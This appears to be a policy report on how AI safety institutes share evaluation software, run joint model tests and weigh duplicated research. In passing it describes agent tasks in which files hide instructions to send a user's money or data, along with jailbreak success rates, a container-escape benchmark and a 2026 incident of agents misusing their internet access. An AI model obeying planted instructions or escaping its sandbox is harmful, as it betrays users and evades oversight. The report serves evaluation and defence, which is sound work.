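| Run | A platform with researchers' machines, data and computing, and a route for turning their work into applications | A secure workplace for research, set up separately by each team |
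| Scale | A way to run the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download | Software to spread one model across many processors |

An institute can adopt one layer without the others. For example, a small institute that only tests models through developers' own services has little use for Scale. The Playbook links to code only where UK AISI has released it, so for some parts an institute gets a description and must write the software itself. The institute also has to find its own computers and people to run them. UK AISI's job advertisement *Software Engineer* mentions several teams that build and support these systems. An institute with ten specialists couldn't staff that many teams, even with free code.

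### Who uses the software?

The best-documented government user outside Britain is US CAISI. UK AISI reports that it helped the American centre adopt the sandboxing toolkit. A member of UK AISI's staff wrote that US CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on the one in Inspect Evals. In an autumn 2025 funding appeal, Arcadia Impact published his statement and reported that two US CAISI employees had sent detailed feedback on Inspect Evals. The Cybench case shows one institute building on a shared test instead of writing its own.

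UK AISI adds that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect and the sandboxes, but it doesn't name them. Outside government, METR, a research group that tests AI models, has built its own platform on Inspect. According to hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, has claimed that nearly all of UK AISI's automated evaluations run on Inspect and that developers such as Anthropic and DeepMind use it too.

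Most of this evidence comes from people who make the software or want money for it. UK AISI's count of more than 240 contributors to Inspect doesn't distinguish between writing a major feature and correcting a typo. Some use of Inspect is also mandatory, because UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires evaluations submitted under it to be built in Inspect.

Apollo Research's decision is better evidence, because Apollo already had a working alternative. Its staff had used their own framework for about a year and had run tens of thousands of test samples on it. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the organization explains that it expected to lose some control over design, wait longer for new features and perhaps spend weeks converting old tests. It still switched after a three-month trial, and announced the decision in November 2024.

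Apollo expected Inspect to add "features which would take us months to build ourselves" (quoted by UK AISI), such as secure sandboxes for agents. This was a forecast rather than a record of time saved, but it was at least partly right, since UK AISI released its sandboxing toolkit nine months later. Apollo had also found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used different software, a problem that a common framework removes.

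### A rough estimate of the saving

The five-week programme for volunteers gives a rough idea of how much work a ready-made test saves. Preparing a benchmark takes about five working days if a volunteer works one day a week, or 25 if they work full-time. An institute that needed 30 of the tests in Inspect Evals would therefore avoid 150 to 750 days of work, or about 7 to 37 staff-months.

That is probably too high for most institutes. An experienced engineer would be faster than volunteers who are still learning. The institute might also have run some of the benchmarks with their original code, or skipped them. It also has to check the code it downloads. The users who replied to Arcadia's call for feedback, six at UK AISI and two at US CAISI, raised problems of trust in the library's code, and Arcadia concluded that users were duplicating effort by running their own quality checks. At two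 days per test, checking 30 tests would take three staff-months, nearly half of the lower estimate.

Institutes could avoid some of this by sharing their checks as well as the code. If ten institutes each spend two days checking the same test, they use 20 days. One could instead spend four days on a more careful check and publish a record of what it ran and found. Even if the other nine each took half a day to read the record and try the test, the total would be 8.5 days.

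Institutes could also share results. Abbas and colleagues propose a database of trusted test logs, because organisations currently waste computing power by reproducing one another's scores. Institutes that use Inspect already produce logs in a common format, so they could build such a database more easily than institutes with different tools. The logs of dangerous tests would have to stay out of it.

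### Are Moonshot and Japan's tool a waste?

Singapore's Moonshot is the second government-backed toolkit used widely enough for the Network to recommend it. The Network's *Best Practice* lists Inspect and Moonshot as frameworks that query models, handle errors and record results, and notes that each comes with a large number of public benchmarks. It doesn't recommend one over the other. Moonshot's main users are companies, while Inspect's are researchers.

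Each team must keep its own connections to developers' models working, and this part of the duplication looks avoidable. Having two versions of the same benchmark can be useful, but only if somebody compares their results. If a model scores 62 per cent on Inspect's version and 71 per cent on Moonshot's with the same settings, at least one version may have a fault that neither team would have noticed alone. If nobody compares them, two institutes may report different scores for the same model without knowing that the software caused the difference.

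Japan's tool shows which parts of a national toolkit have to be local. It includes 258 questions whose answers another AI model marks automatically, and 92 checklist items for people to answer, on topics such as who is accountable for a system. Companies can add their own questions from a spreadsheet and view the results as charts. The tool has no pass mark because it is mainly for comparing a system before and after a change, according to *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025 年度版)* (Japan AISI, 2026), a task force's report on improving the tool.

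The automatic half of this would fit easily into Inspect. Its questions, the policy each answer should follow, and the model that judges the answers correspond to Inspect's inputs, targets and scorer. The Japanese questions, the checklist and the charts are the local contribution. A country in a similar position could write those parts and use an existing toolkit for the rest.

Two toolkits for two kinds of user therefore seem reasonable, and a partly separate Japanese one is defensible. Seven more, one for each remaining member of the Network, would be harder to justify. If institutes keep different tools, they could still save work by agreeing on a common format for datasets and logs, so that a test written for one tool runs on another without weeks of conversion.

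### Upkeep and who pays for it

Inspect Evals still needs work after its release because it relies on other people's code, which can change without warning. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, released version 4.0.0 of one of its packages, some evaluations in Inspect Evals stopped working. Arcadia notes that such a change can also alter how a test works without anyone noticing.

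In autumn 2025, Arcadia asked UK AISI to pay for the equivalent of 3 full-time staff to maintain the library, up from 1.5. UK AISI had its own budget constraints and the contract now had to cover VAT, so Arcadia got enough for 1.2. Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time, presumably per week, to answer most bug reports and code contributions within a few days, but it expected to have fewer than 45. Private donors supplied the missing $50,000 for that quarter, but two of them thought a larger funder should take over.

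Maintaining shared testing software would cost little for the number of users. Arcadia put the cost of three full-time staff at £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 a year. That is 0.6 per cent of UK AISI's planned annual budget of £60 million, and the ten members of the Network would each pay £36,000 if they split it equally. The three staff would work 36 staff-months a year. If ten institutes each kept their own copies of the tests and needed half a person to maintain them, they would use 60 staff-months a year.

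The shortage of money matters because the shared software depends heavily on UK AISI, which pays Inspect's main developers and has been the chief funder of the library. If UK AISI's priorities changed, the licence would let other institutes continue with the code, but they would have to find engineers who understood it. Apollo was confident in 2024 that the Inspect team would maintain the software for "at least a few years", but an institute that uses it in every test might want it maintained for longer.

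On 8 May 2026, the library's maintainers stopped accepting new tests into the central collection because they could no longer guarantee the quality and compatibility of so many in one package. Authors now keep new tests in their own online repositories and submit a short file with their location. Users install each new test separately, so an update to one can't break another. The older tests remain available, and the project is still active, with UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) released on 23 November.

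This makes sharing a test much easier. It also moves some of the checking and upkeep back to authors and users, because most quality checks on new entries now inform users about a bad test but don't block it. An institute that relies on a test from a university group may find two years later that the students who wrote it have left. The institute could keep its own copy, but it would then have to maintain it.

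### Faults that reach every user

Abbas and colleagues warn that a central library can become a single point of failure and spread its errors to everyone who uses it. For example, a scorer might mark "12 km" as wrong because the target is "12". Ten institutes that used it would all underestimate the same model by a similar amount, and might take their agreement as confirmation. If they used ten separate scorers, some would probably mark the answer correctly, and the institutes would see that their results differed. But once someone finds the fault in a shared scorer, one correction is enough for all ten, provided they update their software and rerun the affected tests.

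A fault in a shared sandbox could be more serious, because an agent that learned to escape from one institute's container might be able to escape from everyone's. In March 2026, UK AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. Users of the shared sandboxes can all use it to look for such weaknesses before an agent finds them.

In July 2026, agents in a UK AISI test misused their internet access. The institute had granted that access itself, so the incident seems to have had more to do with local decisions than with shared software. UK AISI described its security changes in October as changes to its own evaluations, and it separately investigated why the model, Mythos 5, had behaved as it did. It is less clear whether any of the changes also improved the shared sandboxes.

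Another institute could install the same software, give an agent internet access and make the same mistake. It would learn more about avoiding this from UK AISI's incident report than from the code. Institutes that share a sandbox should therefore also share their settings, the reasons for them and any near misses.

### Could AI agents write the tests instead?

If AI coding agents can build evaluations with little human effort, institutes have less to gain from sharing code. The template that Generality Labs maintains for writing Inspect tests already includes instructions that let AI agents do parts of the work, and Inspect Evals has quality checks that agents can run. It isn't clear how much time either saves.

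In the earlier example of ten institutes that need the same tool, sharing at the start saved 84 staff-months. If agents cut the building work from 12 staff-months to 4, adaptation from 2 to 1 and packaging from 6 to 3, the saving would fall to 24 staff-months, or to zero with only one partner. If writing code took less work, the case for packaging a tool for one or two partners would weaken well before the case for sharing it with the whole Network disappeared.

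Agents may help less with the slowest parts of the job. The volunteers who prepare benchmarks lose time because papers leave out settings and the original code has bugs, and an agent working from the same paper would also have to guess the missing settings. Someone also has to confirm that a test measures what it should. If agents write code faster than people can check it, checking will be a larger share of the work, and institutes will gain more from sharing checked tests than from sharing code alone.

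Coding agents could also make results harder to compare. Ten institutes could each ask an agent to write the same benchmark in an afternoon and get ten versions with slightly different instructions, time limits and scoring rules. If their scores for a new model then ranged from 40 to 55 per cent, the institutes would have to work out how much of the difference came from the code. A shared version would save them that work even if writing their own took no effort.

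## What have institutes learned by testing models together?

In autumn 2024, three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics test, and their scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. They found the cause because they were in a joint testing exercise, in which several institutes plan a test together, run it on the same models and compare methods and results. The Network has published three of these exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) recorded what each member did in all three and found no later exercise by October 2026.

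| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); UK (cyber security) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); UK (cyber security) |
| Other participants | Unnamed members gave advice | The other seven members | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | For fraud and leaks, two unnamed models run as agents |
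| Languages | Fourteen in one test | Ten | Nine |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 safety prompts per language; two cyber benchmarks | 158 tasks on fraud and leaks; cyber tests |

The institutes wanted to improve their methods, not to decide whether these models were safe, so they chose models that were easy to get and, in the first exercise, tests that were probably too easy.

### How the same test produced different scores

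The British, American and Singaporean teams met every week in October and November 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). One of their three benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The model still scored 96.4 per cent in the American team's test, 94.8 per cent in the British team's and 89.9 per cent in the Singaporean team's.

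The teams exchanged code and output logs, read transcripts together and found that their set-ups used different token limits and different parsers, the code that picks the final answer out of the model's reasoning. Suppose the right answer is 42, and the model mentions 6 and 7 first. If the limit stops the model after the 7, or the parser picks up the 7 by mistake, the program records an error that the model didn't make. After the teams aligned their settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

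The 6.3-point correction reduced the model's apparent error rate from about 10 problems in 100 to fewer than 4, so more than 60 per cent of the apparent errors came from the set-up. The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one, perhaps because the UK used different worked examples, and perhaps partly by chance.

The partners noticed the problem because they shared preliminary results, as Thurnherr recommends. Singapore could have found the fault alone by reading enough transcripts or comparing its score with the developer's. But 89.9 per cent is a believable score, and a private test would have had no published figure for comparison.

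On the second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The test asks questions about a passage, including some the passage doesn't answer, so a model can fail by inventing an answer. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 on a scale that gives partial credit. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US gave detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompts, and got 82.7. The 9.4-point gap between the British and American scores shows how much elicitation can affect a score, even on a simple reading test.

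The US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had given it worked examples only in English, so part of the gap may have been due to the test. Members thought native speakers could help make such comparisons fairer, and tried this in the next exercise.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

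The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages on Moonshot, and a third model graded the answers. Staff at the institutes then checked the grades in one to three languages each, following a guide Singapore had written. Australia and Japan also ran their own tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

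On average, human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though both models stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English results. Jailbreaks were the biggest problem, and in Japan's own run they succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English.

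The results for the automatic grader are more useful to other evaluators. It disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. Japan's institute published a breakdown for 800 answers to one set of prompts, 400 from each model. Reviewers judged 111 of these answers unacceptable, but the grader passed 59 of the 111. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted. An institute that relied on the grader alone would have reported that 90 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, when the reviewers' figure was 80 per cent. More prompts would not have fixed this, because the errors all went in the same direction.

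The grader often misjudged answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought the details encouraged the user to go ahead. In Farsi, the grader missed refusals unless they came at the start. Models answering in Farsi often gave an explanation before refusing, perhaps because Farsi speakers may find a blunt refusal rude.

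Local reviewers also found faults in the prompts. One copyright question involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had already expired in Canada. The Canadian team judged answers by Canadian law, so the request was harmless and did not test a safeguard. The same team found that one model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42 per cent of the time, so a score for "safety in Cantonese" would have meant little without this information.

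The human judgements had weaknesses too. Most languages had only a few reviewers, and most results came from a single run. A Korean reviewer changed their mind about some answers on a second reading. Reviewers could also see the grader's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher. Japan's team suggested hiding the verdicts next time.

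The UK led the cyber security part of the exercise and tested Mistral Large on two benchmarks. It ran 40 Cybench tasks ten times each in English and Korean, for 800 runs, and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each, for 130,000 runs. Other members helped read the logs. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members report that agreeing on prompts at the start and using Inspect made this review faster, but they don't report how much faster or give the model's scores.

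### Agents are harder to grade

In the July 2025 exercise, nine members tested agents, and the US did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the part on fraud and data leaks had 158 tasks. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others began with a harmless request but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A few involved carelessness, such as a user asking the agent to post tweets from a file without noticing that one contained a password.

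To pass, an agent had to refuse malicious tasks without also refusing harmless ones. The institutes used imitation tools, so no money moved when an agent tried to transfer it, which made the tests safer but less realistic.

Members translated the tasks from English into eight languages. The code for the tools was harder to translate than the instructions. Members had to discuss which parts of it to change, and decided to follow the usual coding practice in each language where they could. With two agents and nine languages, including English, a full set of runs would produce 2,844 transcripts. Two models graded the transcripts, and human reviewers checked the grades.

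Adan and colleagues report that the graders disagreed with the reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on which model did the grading. For comparison, a grader that tossed a coin would disagree half the time. The results were worst for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. One of the two graders officially supports only English, which may partly explain this. The figures aren't directly comparable with those from the second exercise, because judging a long series of actions is harder than judging a single answer.

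Drawing on the earlier exercise, the institutes used two graders instead of one, tried translating the grading instructions, and recorded whether an agent's reasoning matched its actions. But they had not adopted Japan's suggestion to hide the graders' verdicts from reviewers.

### Who ran the tests

Singapore and the UK led parts of all three exercises and ran models in each. Australia ran models in two, and the US, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran them in one. The EU office was one of three members that ran tests in the cyber part of the agent exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise.

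Kenya's work became more demanding. In February 2025 its staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading instructions. Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya gained some say over the content but still could not repeat the test under conditions it chose. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise.

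Canada and Kenya may have preferred the roles they had. The published reports may also leave out some of what they did, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. Having one institute run everything is often efficient, but an institute that only translates and grades won't learn how to find a fault in a parser, and will still need a partner's help next time.

### British and American tests of the same model

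The UK and US institutes have also tested models together. In November 2024 they shared results from their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out before Anthropic released it in October. They covered biology, cyber security, software and safety, but ran "separate but complementary tests", as quoted in MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). They also worked together on testing OpenAI's o1 that December.

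Two institutes that run different tests get more information about a model without repeating each other's work, but they can't use the results to check each other. If the American team had set the token limit too low in one of its tests of Claude, a British result from a different test would probably not have revealed the mistake. It is also unclear whether either institute dropped a planned test because the other was running it, which would be the best evidence that they relied on each other.

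In July 2026 the two institutes published a single assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They tested its ability to carry out cyber attacks and released their findings on 23 July, a week after the model came out and four days before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI used two main tests:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model | Most capable models |
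|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench: tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average progress through 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading models on both tests, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. It also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two best earlier models completed it six and seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 45 per cent. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes progress made in failed attempts.

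The simulated network had no defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone and called the assessment preliminary.

The institutes present the results jointly, without saying who ran each test. The Last Ones is a British test. The charts are credited to CAISI and its parent agency, so the American side probably did at least some of the analysis. One institute may have run a test and the other accepted the result, which would have saved more staff time. Or both may have run it and compared scores, which would have provided a check. If the report named who ran each test, other institutes would know how much checking had already been done.

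### From San Diego to the first common guidance

Network members discussed their methods with industry and outside researchers in San Diego in December 2025, and published eight areas of agreement and five open questions two months later. Much of this is general advice. For example, members agreed that evaluators should check the quality of their results even when resources are short, and should consider different languages and cultures. According to UK AISI, they could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

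The two governments described the outcome differently. UK AISI wrote about agreement on AI evaluations in general, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) referred to a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations. NIST added that this consensus reflected many of US CAISI's own efforts, including recently published draft guidance, so although members may have learned from one another in San Diego, they were also partly agreeing to what US CAISI had already written.

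The best practice document of July 2026 turns some of these principles into instructions. Several of them would have helped with problems in the joint exercises:

| Problem in a joint exercise | Advice in the 2026 document |
|---|---|
| Token limits and parsing distorted a mathematics score | Begin with small runs, read transcripts of failures and compare scores with published ones |
| Different prompts moved a reading score by 9.4 points | Score all outputs in the same way, and let the purpose decide whether prompts must also match |
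| An automatic grader passed unacceptable answers | Compare its grades with human ones, and consider using several graders |
| Most language results came from a single run | Run several trials of each question |

The advice on prompts resolves a question from the first exercise. An evaluator who wants to know whether one prompt works better on model A or model B should use the same prompt for both. An evaluator who wants to know the most each model can do may need a different prompt for each, because B might perform poorly with a prompt that suits A. In both cases, the evaluator should score both models' answers by the same rules.

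The document also covers problems that scores alone may not reveal. A company that hosts a model may run a compressed version to save computing power, so the same model can perform differently on two services. The Network's *Best Practice* therefore recommends recording the provider, the exact model version, the settings and the version of the test code. It also advises evaluators to look for signs that a model has detected the test, since it may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

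It is hard to tell how much of this advice came from the joint exercises. Much of it is standard in software testing or statistics, and the document mostly refers readers to NIST's draft guidance and work by UK AISI and Singapore. The exercises may have helped members agree on advice that some of them already followed.

The document is for outside evaluators, including new ones, who will probably begin with ready-made automated tests. It therefore doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, assessments that need specialist judges, tests of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies. Uplift studies measure whether people do a task better with an AI model than with, say, an internet search, and could help show whether a model would make an unskilled person more dangerous.

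These are serious gaps for an institute. The document would not cover the test with 40 break-in tasks described earlier, both because the institute built the test and because it ran the model as an agent. The document refers readers to other guidance, such as METR's for agents and the research organisation RAND's for uplift studies. It has no section on testing in several languages, even though this was the main subject of one joint exercise and part of another. After the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, members planned to agree on further best practices, with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI.

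### Did joint testing save effort?

The institutes measured the models' scores and the disagreements between graders and people, but not how much work they saved. Members had the impression that a common set-up made the cyber review faster in 2025. This is plausible, since nobody had to reconcile different prompts or log formats afterwards, but they had no similar review with separate set-ups to compare it with.

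Joint work also takes staff time. The report on the language exercise lists 46 contributors, and the one on agents lists 70. If each of the 70 spent two weeks on the work, the total would be about 35 staff-months. Some of that time would have gone to meetings and agreeing on common definitions. An institute working alone would have needed less time for these.

Grading in several languages is the clearest case where dividing the work could save effort. Running a full set of 699 prompts on two models produces 1,398 answers. At three minutes per answer, one reviewer would need about 70 hours per language. An institute grading all ten languages alone would need about 700 hours and fluent reviewers for each language. If ten institutes shared the work, each could grade one language and receive the results for the other nine.

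The joint exercise would only have avoided duplication if several institutes had wanted to test all ten languages anyway. Kenya might never have paid for a test in Farsi, or Canada for one in Kiswahili, so much of the work would probably not have happened without the exercise. The members got something new and useful from it, but they may have spent more time in total than they otherwise would have.

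The evidence that joint testing improved methods is better. The teams corrected a score that was wrong by 6.3 points and found that a grader missed more than half of the unacceptable answers in a Japanese sample. They also changed how they worked from one exercise to the next. For agents, they have exposed the grading problem but so far mostly not solved it, since a grader that disagrees with people in up to 41 per cent of cases can't replace them.

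The exercises and meetings also helped build common practice, and the 2026 document is the most visible result. But institutes that agree on a text may still get different scores. The Network could test this by repeating the first exercise with an unfamiliar benchmark. Three teams would follow the document separately, on the same model and with the same goal, and compare their scores before exchanging any code. If the scores were still more than 6 points apart, the guidance would need more detail.

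## When is duplicated research worth keeping?

Duplicated research is worth keeping when an important decision depends on the result, or when nobody yet knows which method will work. In both cases, a second team is most useful if it works differently from the first. In the first joint exercise, for example, the faulty mathematics score was discovered because three teams had run the same test with their own set-ups.

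Thurnherr calls research that relies on too few approaches a "monoculture". The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. She thinks more than one institute should examine certain results and methods.

Araujo and colleagues add that redundant institutions can provide extra lines of defence. They were thinking of institutes whose work overlaps with that of other government agencies or international standards bodies, not of two institutes running the same test. The reasoning also applies to repeated tests, but only if the second test wouldn't miss a problem for the same reason as the first.

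### What a second test can find

Suppose a test has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If two institutes run such tests and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Now suppose both institutes use the same scorer, which has a 10 per cent chance of having a fault that hides the ability, and other, unrelated errors bring each test's total chance of a miss to 20 per cent. The chance that both tests miss the ability is then about 11 per cent, and adding more institutes with the same scorer could not reduce it below 10 per cent.

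A second test also creates more false alarms. If each test wrongly reports a danger in 5 per cent of harmless models, at least one of two independent tests will do so in nearly 10 per cent of them. Institutes therefore shouldn't automatically accept the more worrying result. They need to find out why the two tests disagree, which is easier when the tests are similar.

| How the second institute repeats the test | Errors it can find | Errors it will probably miss |
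|---|---|---|
| Same files and settings | Chance results, or a fault in how one company hosts the model | Faulty scoring, weak elicitation, poor tasks |
| Same tasks, with its own set-up | Faulty scoring, low token limits, weak elicitation | Leaked tasks, or tasks that measure the wrong skill |
| New tasks and its own set-up | Most of the above | A mistaken idea, shared by both teams, of how the harm would happen |

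Rerunning the same files takes little work but finds the fewest errors. Writing new tasks finds the most, but if one institute gets 50 per cent and the other 35 per cent, any of a dozen differences could explain the gap. The institutes can then swap files and change one thing at a time until the scores match.

Whether repeating a study is worth the staff time depends on how likely the repeat is to change a decision. If it takes four staff-months and has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a wrong decision, it is worthwhile when avoiding the mistake is worth more than 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 staff-months. Avoiding a mistake about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could easily be worth more than that, but avoiding one about the model's grammar probably wouldn't be.

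### Several approaches to one problem

Sometimes the problem is that nobody has a good method to repeat. For example, institutes still lack a reliable way to grade agents' transcripts automatically. If three institutes each try a different approach and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

If all three copy one approach, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance of at least one success is still 30 per cent. The average number of successful projects is 0.9 whether or not they copy. But one success is enough if the institute shares it, so three successes at once are partly redundant.

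Each further approach adds less to the chance of success. The first gives a 30 per cent chance, the second adds 21 percentage points, the third about 15 and the fourth about 10. If a solution would save the Network 100 staff-months and each approach takes 12, the third is only just worthwhile and the fourth isn't. The economist F. M. Scherer reviewed calculations of this kind in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) and found that larger benefits justify more approaches.

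Approaches that look different may depend on the same assumption. Suppose that all three grading methods work only if an agent's written reasoning shows what it is really trying to do, and that there is a 60 per cent chance that it does. If so, each method has a 50 per cent chance of success, and otherwise none can work. Each method still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 66 to 52.5 per cent:

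0.6 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.525

More methods of this kind could never raise the chance of success above 60 per cent. The third adds only 7.5 points, so it would no longer be worth 12 staff-months. If the third institute chose a method that did not use the agent's written reasoning and had an independent 30 per cent chance, it would add 16.5 points. A team that wants to add variety should therefore look for an assumption that the others share and try to do without it.

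Carrying every project to completion is expensive, so the timing of parallel work matters. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) modeled mathematically when the US Air Force should run projects in parallel. He treated development as a series of decisions, in which early work reveals which project is most promising. Running several projects at once made most sense in the early, cheaper stages, especially when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design to pursue, and could build prototypes for much less than the cost of the whole system. He also thought it might sometimes be worth developing several systems completely and choosing between them after testing.

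The three institutes could, for instance, each spend one staff-month on a trial of their grading method and then put 11 more into the best one. That would take 14 staff-months instead of 36, though a month may be too short to identify the best method. They could also try the methods one after another and stop at the first success. This would take about 26 staff-months on average and keep the 66 per cent chance of success, but it could take three times as long. An institute that has to advise its government before a model's release may not be able to wait.

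### Working apart does not guarantee variety

Keeping institutes apart so that they don't influence one another may not lead them to try different approaches. Institutes that never talk may still choose the same method because they have read the same papers. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) write in *The simple economics of research portfolios* that solutions as well as problems can be "in the air".

Suppose three institutes know of three independent approaches and each picks one at random. The chance that they pick three different ones is 22 per cent. The overall chance that at least one institute succeeds is about 52 per cent, assuming again that institutes with the same approach succeed or fail together. If they compare plans first and choose different approaches, the chance rises to 66 per cent. Comparing plans helps even more if one approach is more fashionable than the others. Sharing plans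 can therefore reduce duplication and increase variety, provided that institutes use the information to choose different approaches.

### Why a shared method can be hard to replace

Sharing can also lead institutes to agree too early on a method that is then hard to replace, which Thurnherr calls lock-in. Suppose ten institutes adopt a new way of scoring agents. They train staff to use it, adapt their software and build up two years of scores. If one of them then finds a better method and switches to it, it can no longer compare its new scores with its old ones or its partners'. Each institute may prefer the better method but still wait for the others to switch first.

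Early sharing makes lock-in to a bad method more likely, because partners may adopt a method before anyone has tested it thoroughly. Thurnherr gives no example of institutes stuck this way, and testers do sometimes switch tools, as Apollo Research did when it adopted Inspect. Institutes also have to replace saturated tests often. Lock-in is probably a greater risk for habits that carry over from one test to the next, such as using a standard token limit or a favourite model for grading answers.

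Institutes can make an early method easier to replace by calling it provisional and setting a date to review it. When they switch, they can run the old and new methods on the same few models so that people can still interpret the old scores.

### Can a group learn more by communicating less?

Philosophers and social scientists have used computer models of research groups to study early agreement. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model developed by two economists in two influential papers, published in 2007 and 2010. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with the example of doctors choosing between an old drug and a new one.

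The doctors know that the old drug works 50 per cent of the time. The new drug works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors think the rate could be either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better. In every round, doctors with a belief above 0.5 give it to 1,000 patients, and the others use the old drug. Each doctor then sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

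A doctor starts with a belief of 0.52 that the new drug is better. By bad luck, it works for only 480 of her 1,000 patients. A result this bad or worse would happen about one time in ten. With 40 more failures than successes, the odds that the new drug is better are multiplied by (0.501 ÷ 0.499)⁻⁴⁰, or about 0.85. Her belief falls to 0.48, and she goes back to the old drug. She already knows how well the old drug works, so she learns nothing about the new one from treating later patients.

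If every doctor sees every result, one doctor's unlucky results with a new drug lower everyone's confidence in it. The whole group may then abandon the drug, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the doctors are linked in a ring, only that doctor's two neighbours see the results at first, and doctors further away are more likely to keep testing. Zollman compared groups of three to ten people and found that those with more links agreed faster but were more often wrong.

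In their 2007 paper *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar pattern with a different kind of problem. Simulated workers looked for a good combination of many choices, where changing one could affect how well the others worked. Each worker copied the best solution among their contacts if it beat their own, and otherwise tried a small change. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but groups with fewer links often did better in the long run because they explored more solutions before settling on one.

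The advantage of fewer links, which seems to support keeping early research private, is limited to a small range of conditions. Rosenstock and colleagues found this by rerunning Zollman's 2007 model at least 10,000 times for each of many combinations of settings. With ten people and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring was less than 2 percentage points more reliable if the better option worked 51 per cent of the time. At 52.5 per cent or more, there was no difference. This is because 1,000 trials are much less likely to mislead when the options differ more. The chance of seeing fewer than 500 successes from the better option is about 46 per cent if its true rate is 50.1 per cent, and about 5 per cent if it is 52.5 per cent.

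The ring's advantage also shrank in large groups. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time and the ring always did. The ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Smaller batches of data increased the ring's advantage, because short runs of results are more often misleading.

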